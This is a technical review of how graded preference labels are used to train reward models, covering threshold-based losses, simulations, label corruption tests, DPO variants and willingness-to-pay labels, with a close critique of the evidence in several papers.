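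#### Why the thresholds can grow without limit

Suppose a pair labeled +2 has a reward gap of 2, midway between thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5. The likelihood loss is 1.41. Doubling every reward and threshold puts the gap at 4 and the thresholds at 3 and 5. The gap is still midway between the thresholds, but the interval is wider relative to the noise, so the loss falls to 0.77. Multiplying the original values by 10 reduces the loss to 0.01.

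The same happens to every pair in its correct interval, so perfectly separated labels have no finite best solution. The loss for a pair on the wrong side of a threshold eventually grows in proportion to the scale, so contradictory labels stop the scale from growing indefinitely. For example, if one annotator gives a pair +1 and another gives it +3, no gap falls in both intervals. But HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 supply one combined label per pair, and a large reward model may be able to memorise most of those.

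To counter this growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds in their HelpSteer3 run kept growing throughout training. With λ = 1 they settled within the first 100,000 steps, while with λ = 0.1 they jumped suddenly between stable periods. The researchers had to exclude model versions saved during these jumps, when the rewards were unreliable. The best λ was between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset, so anyone using the method must still choose λ by trial.

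### How much the choice of loss matters

Liu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind do not need extra tie and threshold parameters if the goal is only to learn a reward. The thresholds explain the labels, but the developer discards them after training and keeps only the scores. They therefore matter for the reward only if a simpler loss would produce different scores.

The next table shows the reward gap that each loss would produce for three pairs, given unlimited labels from annotators who follow the threshold model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The annotators use a six-level scale with thresholds at 0, ±1.5 and ±2.5. The margins and weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the soft labels are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The ordered logit has thresholds at 0, ±2.55 and ±4.25, which are the true thresholds multiplied by 1.7 to convert them roughly to the units of logistic noise.

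| Loss | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the strength | 0.81 | 2.04 | 10.4 |
| Margin | 1.60 | 3.63 | 13.3 |
| Weight | 0.96 | 2.44 | 11.4 |
| Soft label | 0.45 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| Squared error | 0.54 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| Ordered logit | 0.84 | 2.06 | 6.9 |

For the running pair, with a strength of 1.2, the same annotators produce gaps from 1.05 to 3.63. Most of this spread is a change of unit, because the pair's true strength is 2.4 times that of the weakest pair and every loss gives a ratio between 2.2 and 2.6. Developers using RLHF can compensate for a change of unit by adjusting the size of the penalty they subtract from the reward to keep the chat model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues are therefore largely right for modest preferences.

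The losses differ more for strong preferences. The strongest pair is 8 times as strong as the weakest. The ordered logit gives a ratio of 8.2, and the margin loss also gives a ratio close to 8, although its constants have no theoretical basis. Squared error gives 5.4, and dropping the strength gives 12.8. A developer who uses average reward to weigh many small improvements against a few serious errors could therefore reach different conclusions with different losses.

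The gaps above 10 are also theoretical. At a strength of 4, annotators choose the worse response about once in 30,000 judgements, so real data would contain no flips for this pair. With a loss that keeps falling as the gap grows, the size of the gap would then depend on the other pairs, the limits of the model and the length of training. Losses with finite targets avoid this problem, but the developer's choice of constants determines their targets for the strongest label.

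Afsharrad and colleagues are therefore right that the constants were chosen arbitrarily, but the resulting rewards aren't necessarily poor. The same criticism applies to Liu and colleagues, since a soft-label loss also needs a number for every level. Thresholds are worth the extra parameters when the developer wants to predict the labels themselves or combine datasets whose scales differ. They are also needed to test the model, because a loss without label probabilities can't be used to predict how often annotators should use each label.

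### Integer codes as measurements

Psychologists have long averaged the numeric codes from rating scales as if they were measurements. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert" scales, which offer a fixed set of ordered answers. Every article that analysed ordered data used a model meant for continuous measurements. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the alternatives, counts 68 such articles.

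Liddell and Kruschke show that this practice can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse their order. A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* explains how. The average code depends on the noise as well as the underlying mean, because noise near the top of a scale can lower the code but has little room to raise it. The same thing happens on the running seven-level scale:

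| Pair | True strength | Noise | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.5 | 1 | 2.32 |
| X | 2.5 | 2 | 1.94 |
| Y | 2.2 | 1 | 2.09 |
| Z | 2.0 | 1 | 1.93 |

W and X are equally strong but have clearly different averages. X and Z differ in strength but have almost the same average. X is stronger than Y but has a lower average. A reward model trained with squared error would learn these averages, and more labels would only make it reproduce the wrong order more reliably. Liddell and Kruschke find that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem, and that no analysis that treats the codes as measurements can reliably detect it.

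They recommend ordered probit models, but an ordered probit can fix the reversal only if it lets the noise differ between X and Y. With the true thresholds and the noise set to 1 for every pair, it would estimate X's strength at about 2.1, still below Y's 2.2. Afsharrad and colleagues' models use one noise level throughout. With fixed thresholds and many labels per pair, their all-threshold loss ranks pairs in exactly the order of their average codes, because its slope is zero when the predicted number of thresholds below the judgement equals the average number in the labels.

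Binary labels are no better here. Annotators would choose the better response 89% of the time for X and 99% for Y, so a Bradley–Terry model would give X about half of Y's reward gap, whereas the integer codes at least keep X and Y close together.

### Strength inferred from models or votes

When a dataset doesn't record preference strength, some researchers estimate it from the binary labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They used the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses as the preference strength. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

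To check these estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest inferred strength, 54.4% of those nearest zero and 16.4% of the lowest 500. The estimates are therefore good at finding labels that another judge would reverse. But agreement on which response is better doesn't show that a pair with an average gap of 8 differs twice as much in quality as one with a gap of 4.

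The researchers then used the average gap in a new loss, either as a margin or as a soft label. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. The soft label is σ applied to the average gap, so the new model's target is the old models' average gap. In one pair from the paper, the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over detailed advice on studying for a test. The pair's average gap is −5.86, which gives a soft label of 0.003 and in effect reverses the annotator's choice.

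This procedure can remove random differences between training runs, but the ten models were trained on the same labels, so the new model will be trained to reproduce any error they share. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the method, reports that the models disagreed most about the size of the gap at the two extremes. Like any Bradley–Terry fit, the ensemble will also assign a strong preference wherever nearly everyone agrees, even if the responses differ only by a misspelling.

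Vote shares have the same limitation. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as the share of several annotators who prefer a response, but its experiments use scores from an AI model. With the soft-label loss above, a vote share adds nothing to the separate votes, because the loss for a share of 2/3 is exactly the average of the losses for two votes for A and one for B. Shares from a few votes are also crude. On the running pair, three annotators would all choose A 69% of the time, and a share of 1 has no finite target.

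That paper proposes a different loss for direct preference optimisation, in which the reward comes from how much more likely the chat model makes a response than the original model did. The loss is −log σ((2p − 1)g), where p is the soft label and g is the gap between the two responses' rewards. For a label of 0.85, the loss always pushes the gap wider, but more weakly as the gap grows. Its slope is −0.29 at a gap of 0.5 and −0.04 at a gap of 4. For a label of 0.5, the slope is always zero, so an even split has no effect on training. The paper argues that forcing equally good responses to have equal likelihoods causes unnecessary changes to the model. This loss suits a developer who thinks an even vote gives no useful information about the two scores, whereas the ordinary soft-label loss treats the same vote as evidence that they should be equal.

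The paper also describes a squared-error loss whose target is proportional to 2p − 1. A unanimous vote then has a finite target, and a share of 0.85 has a target 70% as large. The developer sets the largest target with a tuning constant, so unanimous votes from three people and three hundred lead to the same gap.

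## Experiments with simulated labels and added noise

Researchers can't check a reward model against the true strength of people's preferences, because nobody knows it. In a simulation, they choose the strengths themselves or take them from another model, then generate labels by a fixed rule. They therefore know which labels are wrong, and they can label the same pair on several scales. The results hold for annotators who follow the rule, so how well they apply to people depends on how closely the rule resembles human judgement.

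### Finer labels drawn from a model

Liu and colleagues used a simulation to compare four levels of granularity. They started with a public dataset of 77,016 comparisons that records only which response is better. A reward model with 27 billion parameters, which they call the oracle, was trained on the same dataset and scored both responses in each pair. The researchers converted each score gap into a probability and treated it as the share of a population that prefers the first response.

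The researchers used the share itself as a continuous label and drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from it at random, so that every kind of label had the same average. They then used the soft-label loss to train two small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They trained each model five times on each type of label.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each trained model scored the better response higher. The researchers tested the models on 1,024 held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons.

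| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Continuous | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On RewardBench, continuous labels beat binary ones by about five percentage points, much more than the variation between runs. Going from two levels to three accounts for at least two-thirds of that gain. On the held-out pairs, Llama gained only half a point, or about five pairs in 1,024, and Gemma did slightly worse with five levels than with three.

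These results fit the theory only loosely, because the theorem that Liu and colleagues prove about overfitting concerns new data from the same source as the training data, where they measured almost no gain. The large gain came on data from other sources, which the theorem doesn't cover. Models that fit random errors in their labels may learn patterns that hurt performance only slightly on data from the same source but more on data from other sources. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

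The rule for drawing labels also favours the finer scales, because the simulated annotator uses only the two levels nearest to the population share for each pair. In the running example, where 88.5% of people prefer response A, a binary label is B 11.5% of the time. A three-level label is A 77% of the time and a tie 23% of the time, but never B, so adding a tie option removes every label that contradicts the oracle.

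People who follow the threshold model would still make some of these errors. The next table compares the two rules for the running pair. It uses the researchers' codes for the five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1) and, for the threshold model, a tie band of ±0.5 with further thresholds at ±1.5.

| Scale | Labels for B, two nearest levels | Variance of the label | Labels for B, threshold model | Variance of the label |
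|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 11.5% | 0.102 | 11.5% | 0.102 |
| Three levels | 0% | 0.044 | 4.5% | 0.073 |
| Five levels | 0% | 0.010 | 4.5% | 0.050 |

Five levels reduce the variance by 90% under the simulated rule and by about half under the threshold model. The simulated rule chooses between the two nearest levels, which gives the smallest variance of any rule that keeps the average label equal to the population share. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on how much finer labels could help by reducing variance at this level of disagreement. Simulating a latent judgement and cutting it at thresholds would give a less favourable estimate and include the bias that fixed thresholds cause.

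The researchers also chose how much the simulated population disagreed. The oracle's raw score gaps implied almost unanimous agreement on most pairs, so the researchers divided every gap by 20/3. A raw gap of 8 becomes 1.2, and the share preferring the better response falls from 99.97% to 77%. They justified this by citing two datasets in which many preferences are weak. They also wanted about half of the three-level labels to be ties.

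We can work out from that second aim how noisy the binary labels were. Under the two-nearest rule, a pair's chance of a tie is exactly twice its chance of a binary flip, so if half the three-level labels were ties, about a quarter of the binary labels contradicted the oracle. Without the division by 20/3, almost no binary labels would have contradicted it, and finer labels would have had little noise to remove.

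### Replacing comparisons with ties

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. The tied and untied pairs both came from the three-level labels, so the untied pairs always agreed with the oracle.

| Ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
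| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Training on ties alone fails because a model can minimise the loss by giving every response the same score. When ties make up between 0% and 75% of the training data, RewardBench accuracy shows no steady trend, and held-out accuracy rises by one or two points at most. These results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that some ties improve learning, at least if the aim is to pick the better response.

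Ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the reward gaps. With no ties, Gemma's cross-entropy loss against the oracle's probabilities was 6.48. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so Gemma was wildly overconfident even though it chose the right response in 93.6% of held-out pairs. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.60. The untied labels contained no flips, so nothing in them stopped the gaps from growing, while ties pull the scores of similar responses together. Llama's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33. (That is lower than the 0.57 it reached with continuous labels in the granularity experiment, so the two experiments probably measured loss against different probabilities.)

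The set with 75% ties had only 8,192 pairs with a direction, yet accuracy barely changed. Either the ties made up for the missing directions or 8,192 directions were enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would have helped show which, but Liu and colleagues don't report that test. They expect that dropping the ties would reduce accuracy.

Both experiments suggest that finer labels helped mainly by avoiding flips, which are labels that favor the wrong response. Llama scored 76.6% on RewardBench after training on 32,768 untied labels with no flips, and 76.7% after training on about 76,000 binary labels, roughly a quarter of which were flipped. The comparison isn't exact, because pairs with a clear preference were less likely to become ties, so the smaller set was also easier to learn from.

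### Ranking by adding up labels

Xu and colleagues ran simulations to check their theorem that binarised labels eventually give more accurate rankings than graded ones. They generated the labels from the formula used in the theorem, in which the recorded level of strength does not depend on the size of the true difference. The simulations therefore show how many labels are needed before binarising improves the rankings, but they don't test whether the formula describes how people label.

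The first simulation used two items and four levels of preference strength. The better item won 52.5%, 55% or 57% of comparisons, and the number of comparisons ranged from 50 to 500. Each setting was run a million times to measure how often the labels added up in favour of the better item. Graded labels favoured it more often than binarised labels when there were few comparisons, but less often when there were many.

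Part of the early advantage of graded labels comes from the scoring, which counts a draw as a failure. When the better item wins 55% of comparisons and the four levels are almost equally common, a normal approximation for 50 comparisons gives a success rate of about 73% for graded labels and 71% for binarised ones. But binarised labels produce far more draws. If draws were settled by a coin toss, binarised labels would already be ahead, with a success rate of about 76% against 74% for graded labels. With 500 comparisons, draws hardly matter, and the error rates are about 2.2% for graded labels and 1.4% for binarised ones.

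The researchers also ranked 10, 20 or 40 items with evenly spaced strengths, repeating each setting 1,000 times. In every setting they report, rankings from binarised labels had fewer pairs in the wrong order than rankings from graded labels. They varied how strength affects the direction of a label and how common each level is. The advantage of binarisation was largest where the levels varied most relative to their average. It was smaller when level k had a frequency proportional to e^−k², because about 95% of labels are then at the weakest level and the graded data are almost binary.

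Their test on real data used film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. They kept films with at least 200 ratings and treated the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, leaving out differences of zero. For each pair of films, they put 70% of the comparisons in a training set and picked the better film by either the sum of the differences or the sum of their signs. They then counted how many of the remaining comparisons favoured that film, and repeated the split 100 times.

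Binarised comparisons predicted the held-out directions more accurately. The paper reports a paired t statistic of 18.6 and a p-value of 3.4 × 10^−77, but shows the accuracies only in a plot. These two values are compatible only if the test used at least half a million results. The average advantage would then be less than 3% of the standard deviation of the paired differences. The test probably counted each film pair again for every split. These results share films, users and ratings, so they aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

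The measure of success also favours binarisation. If most users slightly prefer film X and a minority strongly prefer film Y, the test counts Y as the wrong answer, even when Y has the higher average rating. A test of whether strength is useful would also have to score predictions of the held-out rating differences.

### Corrupting labels from people

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted some of the human labels in HelpSteer2 and trained their ordered logit with symmetric thresholds on the resulting data, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They tested two kinds of corruption. One moved a label up or down by one level with equal probability, stopping at the ends of the scale. The other replaced the label with a random choice from the seven levels between −3 and +3.

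The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy, normal and hard comparisons. The middle column gives the expected share of preferences that random replacement reverses. This share is less than half the corruption rate because a random label often has the right direction or is a tie.

| Labels corrupted | Shifted: RewardBench | Shifted: RM-Bench | Reversed by random labels | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench |
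|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The one-level shift is equally likely to go up or down, so it adds random noise and leaves the average label unchanged except at the ends of the scale. On the seven-level scale in the running example, it would add about as much variance as the existing judgement noise. Afsharrad and colleagues, however, describe the shift as systematic noise and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases.

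The shift also never reverses a preference, because a +1 becomes a tie or a +2, and a −1 becomes a tie or a −2. Even when every label moves, the only pairs that gain a false preference are those that people had labelled as ties. It is therefore unsurprising that models trained on these labels still choose the right response.

The experiment leaves out two kinds of consistently biased annotator. An annotator who always overstates preferences would turn +1 into +2 and −1 into −2. Learned thresholds could plausibly adjust by moving towards zero, because a smaller reward gap would be enough for a strong label. An annotator who leans towards one screen position would raise every label by a level. This would be a harder test for the model, because symmetric thresholds can't represent that bias.

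Random replacement does more damage, as expected. At 25% corruption, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench and by 8.2 points on its reasoning questions. The statement in the paper's main text that performance at this level matches the baseline therefore does not hold for RewardBench.

With one training run for each condition, it's hard to tell whether a drop of that size is real. Among the shifted labels, 100% corruption gave a higher RewardBench score than 75% or no corruption, and the reasoning score rose from 72.6% to 88.1% between the two highest corruption levels. More corruption shouldn't improve a model, so differences of three or four points may be chance. The clean RewardBench score also seems to come from a model trained for eight passes through the data, while the others were trained for five. The decline under random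 replacement from 50% upwards is too large and steady to explain this way.

Even the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8% on the reasoning questions, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model can evidently score well above chance on part of a benchmark without having learned anything about people's preferences. An arbitrary bias toward short answers could be enough, for example.

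The researchers applied the corruption only to their own method. To show that graded labels make training more robust, they would also need to binarise the same corrupted labels and train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on them. Under the one-level shift, such a model might do just as well, because the shift leaves the direction of most preferences unchanged.

### Flips that depend on the gap

Random replacement resembles a lapse, whereas judgement noise mostly flips close comparisons. Some simulations reproduce judgement noise by making the chance of a flip depend on the reward gap. Liu and colleagues generated their binary labels this way, and Sun and colleagues used similar flips in a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. A scaling study from September 2026 also used such flips, and 33.6% of its labels differed from the noiseless ones.

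A flip rate of a third sounds severe, but it may only mean that most of the pairs are close. If true strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and the judgement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the share of flipped labels is

$$\text{share flipped} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right)$$

When strengths vary as much as the noise, a quarter of the labels flip, roughly the rate in Liu and colleagues' binary labels. For 33.6% to flip, strengths must vary about 0.57 times as much as the noise. The model has no careless annotators, and almost every label on a very clear pair is still correct.

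Two kinds of label noise with the same overall flip rate can have very different effects on what a reward model learns. The next table compares flips from Gaussian judgement noise with a rule that flips each label with probability 33.6%, regardless of the pair. The last two columns give the Bradley–Terry reward gap that a model would learn from unlimited binary labels.

| True strength | Flips from judgement noise | Flips at a constant rate | Learned gap, judgement noise | Learned gap, constant rate |
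|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 33.6% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 33.6% | 2.04 | 0.68 |

With a constant flip rate, the near-tie and the running pair get the same reward gap, so the labels contain no information about which preference is stronger. They do under judgement noise, because the flip rate then depends on preference strength. A model could still learn which response is better in both pairs under either rule, so a simulation that reports only accuracy can't show whether the model has recovered preference strength.

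## Training experiments with graded labels from people

When the labels come from people, researchers judge a reward model by how often it picks the better response, or by the quality of a chat model trained with the same labels.

For Llama 2, Meta trained its helpfulness reward model with no margin, a small margin and a large one. Both margins raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point. Most of the gain was on pairs labelled "significantly better", and the large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs.

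Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared more ways of training reward models on HelpSteer2. Weighting the loss by preference strength gave better RewardBench results than adding a margin or using plain binary training, and did about as well as regression on ratings of single responses. Their best model, which scored 94.1%, was trained first by regression and then with the weighted loss. The regression model was trained on different labels and with a different loss, so its result doesn't show what finer labels contribute.

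In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde et al., 2021), people compared two robot movements with a slider instead of just choosing one. Simulations and two user studies suggested that robots learned more effectively from the slider. The result may not carry over to chat reward models, which have billions of parameters. In this kind of robotics work, the reward is usually a weighted sum of a few features of the robot's path, so each slider position gives a lot of information about a small number of unknown weights.

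### Learned thresholds against fixed constants

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of losses for graded labels. They trained three base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral and Zephyr with 7 billion each, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Three of the six losses use a margin, a weight or a soft label chosen in advance. The other three learn thresholds: the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, the same model with asymmetric thresholds, and the all-threshold loss.

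The table compares the symmetric ordered logit with whichever fixed-constant loss did best in each setting. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Labels and base model | RewardBench, best fixed loss | RewardBench, ordered logit | RM-Bench, best fixed loss | RM-Bench, ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 (weight) | 77.9 | 63.0 (weight) | 64.7 |
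| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 62.7 (soft label) | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 (soft label) | 80.7 | 67.3 (weight) | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 (weight) | 74.9 | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 (weight) | 76.4 | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 |

The symmetric ordered logit scored highest of the six losses in seven of the twelve settings. It lost in three of the four Mistral settings, and by 3.9 points for Zephyr on HelpSteer2. Its largest win, for Llama on HelpSteer2, came mostly from RewardBench's reasoning questions, where it scored 80.4% and the margin loss scored 70.3%.

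A developer has to pick one loss before seeing the results, so averages over all twelve settings are a fairer guide. The symmetric ordered logit averages 71.1%, the weighted loss 69.4%, the margin loss 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%. However, more than half of the symmetric ordered logit's lead over the weighted loss comes from one trained model, Llama on HelpSteer2.

Learning the thresholds does not guarantee a better model. The all-threshold loss averages 68.0% and the asymmetric ordered logit 67.6%, both below the margin and weighted losses.

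The symmetric version scored 3.5 points higher than the asymmetric one on average, and 7.9 points higher in one setting. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric, but unstable training seems a more likely cause than anything about the annotators. The asymmetric version has only three extra numbers to learn in a model with billions, and if people's thresholds were symmetric, it could learn nearly symmetric ones and score about the same.

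The researchers trained each model once, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. One clue is that the clean baseline in their corruption tests scored 41.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while the model in the main results scored 48.7%. Both used the same loss, base model and dataset, though the baseline may have had fewer passes through the data.

All six losses use preference strength, so the main comparison can't show whether recording strength helped. Testing that requires a model trained only on the direction of preference, which appears only in a separate analysis of errors.

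### How large the errors are

Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. It made 433 errors on RewardBench, while the symmetric ordered logit made 282, or 35% fewer. This is their most direct evidence for using graded labels, although it comes from only one run of each model. The ordered logit also trained on ties, which the plain loss has to leave out.

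They put more emphasis on the size of the errors, meaning the difference between the two scores when a model scores the worse response higher. The average error fell by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501, and the largest fell from about 20 to about 2.5.

These are raw reward differences, not adjusted for the two models' different scales. The plain loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, while the penalty on large thresholds limits the rewards in the ordered logit. Dividing every score from the plain model by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.501 and its largest to about 2.6, almost exactly the ordered logit's figures, but the model would still make the same 433 mistakes. We would therefore expect the reported fall in error size from a change of unit alone.

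The unit does matter if someone reads the gaps between scores as probabilities. A gap of 3.8 in favour of the worse response means 98% confidence in the wrong answer, and a gap of 0.5 means 62%. But a developer can fix that kind of overconfidence by dividing all the rewards by one number, chosen on held-out labels. A fair comparison of error sizes would first rescale both models' rewards in this way, or divide each model's average error by its average gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

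### Turning scores back into labels

A researcher can also use a model with thresholds to predict the label itself, by binning the model's reward gaps at those thresholds. Binning discards differences within a level, but it lets the researcher compare the predictions directly with the annotators' labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact accuracy in one place and 29.7% in another. The figures come from different datasets.

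| | Exact label | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, validation pairs | about 55% | about 85% | about 0.6 |
| HelpSteer2, training pairs | 60.2% | 95.7% | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer2, test pairs | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2, and in most of its subsets the labels cluster near −2 and +2, so its labels may be easier to predict. The gap between training and test accuracy on HelpSteer2 suggests that the model memorised many labels. The model was exactly right on 29.7% of the test pairs, which is only slightly better than the roughly 21% it would get by always answering "tie".

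The researchers also froze models trained with the margin, weighted and soft-label losses, then fitted thresholds to bin their reward gaps. Exact accuracy on the test pairs was only 16.1%, 10.9% and 12.9%, respectively. They conclude that a model has to learn the thresholds and rewards together.

Those baselines are suspiciously weak, because all three get fewer labels exactly right than always answering "tie" would. The weighted model's predictions are off by 2.67 levels on average, while always answering "tie" would be off by at most about 2.4.

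The cause may lie in the printed procedure, which always subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score but keeps the sign of the label. If the code does the same, a correctly ranked pair has a positive gap whether its label is +2 or −2, and no set of thresholds can separate the two labels. Until someone repeats the test with gaps and labels that use the same sign convention, it is weak evidence against binning the scores after training.

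### Margins, response length and prompt difficulty

Khorasani and colleagues tested graded labels by training chat models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the reward measures how much more likely training has made a response. Their full method changes binary DPO in three ways. It subtracts a margin of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the recorded preference strength. It divides each response's reward by the response's length, because the reward otherwise adds up over every word. It also divides the whole comparison score by a noise level that a small network predicts from the prompt.

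The next table shows these changes separately for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3. The two middle columns show how often Skywork, a separate reward model, gave the method's answers a higher score than those of a model trained with binary DPO, on panels of 400 and 800 prompts. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

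| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Strength margins | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins and prompt noise | 59.4% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Margins and length adjustment | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| All three | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Margins alone account for about 5 of the full method's 15-point lead over binary DPO on the larger panel, and for none of its lead on AlpacaEval. The results are weaker still for a smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which won 50.6% of 800 prompts with margins and 52.2% of 224 prompts when trained on HelpSteer2. Both confidence intervals include 50%.

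If strength labels help a model avoid its worst answers, its average score should improve at least as clearly as its win rate. For the larger model on 800 prompts, the interval for the win rate was 51.4% to 58.2%, entirely above 50%. The average Skywork score rose by 0.32, but its interval of −0.17 to 0.82 includes zero, so the evidence for a better average is less clear than the evidence for more wins.

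Other uses of the same strength labels gave mixed results. A method with margins three-quarters as large won 52.8% of the 800 prompts. Another method turned the labels into soft labels and won 45.8%, which was worse than ignoring strength. Its soft labels were extreme, with a target probability of 90% even for "slightly better".

Most of the full method's advantage comes from combining the length adjustment with the prompt network. On the larger panel, the network added about 1 point without the length adjustment and almost 9 points with it. The comparison isn't exact, because the version without the adjustment used noise levels from the smaller model. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the full method beat the version with the network switched off 57.7% of the time.

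SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for length but doesn't use preference strength, won 58.9% of the 800 prompts, more than margins won with or without the length adjustment. SimPO also drops the comparison with the original model, so the difference isn't due to strength alone, but a developer can get gains of this size without graded labels.

The experiments don't include a run of the full method without margins. Such a run would still be affected by preference strength, because the prompt network learns from the difference between a preliminary model's reward gap and the margin. To measure how much the method depends on graded labels, researchers would have to give every pair the same strength, then retrain both the prompt network and the chat model.

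Khorasani and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs. They also used results from the 400-prompt panel to choose the full method's configuration for the larger model, so the 800-prompt results are the better guide.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choosing the best chat model requires a measure of preference strength that can be added up across prompts. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The first model loses on two of the three prompts.

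The proof that binary labels are insufficient uses two models and two prompts. Two developers agree that model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 to the second, so their binary labels are identical. But one developer cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Any training method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

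The proof assumes labels without noise, so it does not rule out inferring the strength of a preference from how often its label flips. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this would work, because people agree almost unanimously about both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, and most datasets have only one comparison per pair.

The proof extends to any scale with a limited number of labels. On a seven-level scale, two developers could both give the medical correction +3 even if one values it at 5 and the other at 100. Finer grades reduce the range of disagreements possible between people who give identical labels, but some disagreement is always possible within a top category that has no upper limit.

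#### How the amounts were collected

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators to rank two responses and enter the most they would pay to get the better one, though no money changed hands. In some batches, annotators instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The final dataset mixes both kinds of answer.

The dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The five annotators were undergraduates and freelancers, and the freelancers had experience of labelling AI responses. The annotators reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing. In a small separate test, their judgements matched about 67% of the time.

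People differ in how freely they would spend, so the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This puts the five annotators on a common scale if their pairs differed equally in quality. But no two annotators judged the same pair in the training data. If one annotator happened to receive more serious errors, the division would shrink that person's amounts, and nobody could detect this from the training labels.

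Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough of these labels, a reward model trained with squared error will lead to the best available chat model. The proof treats each stated amount as the exact difference in value and assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator. They also say that the amounts come from hired annotators, but the preferences that matter are the developer's.

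Some of their checks on the labels are weaker than they seem. For example, the amounts have a more sharply peaked distribution than a logistic curve, and they count this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the logistic curve in that model describes the noise when people judge one pair repeatedly, and doesn't restrict how strengths vary from pair to pair.

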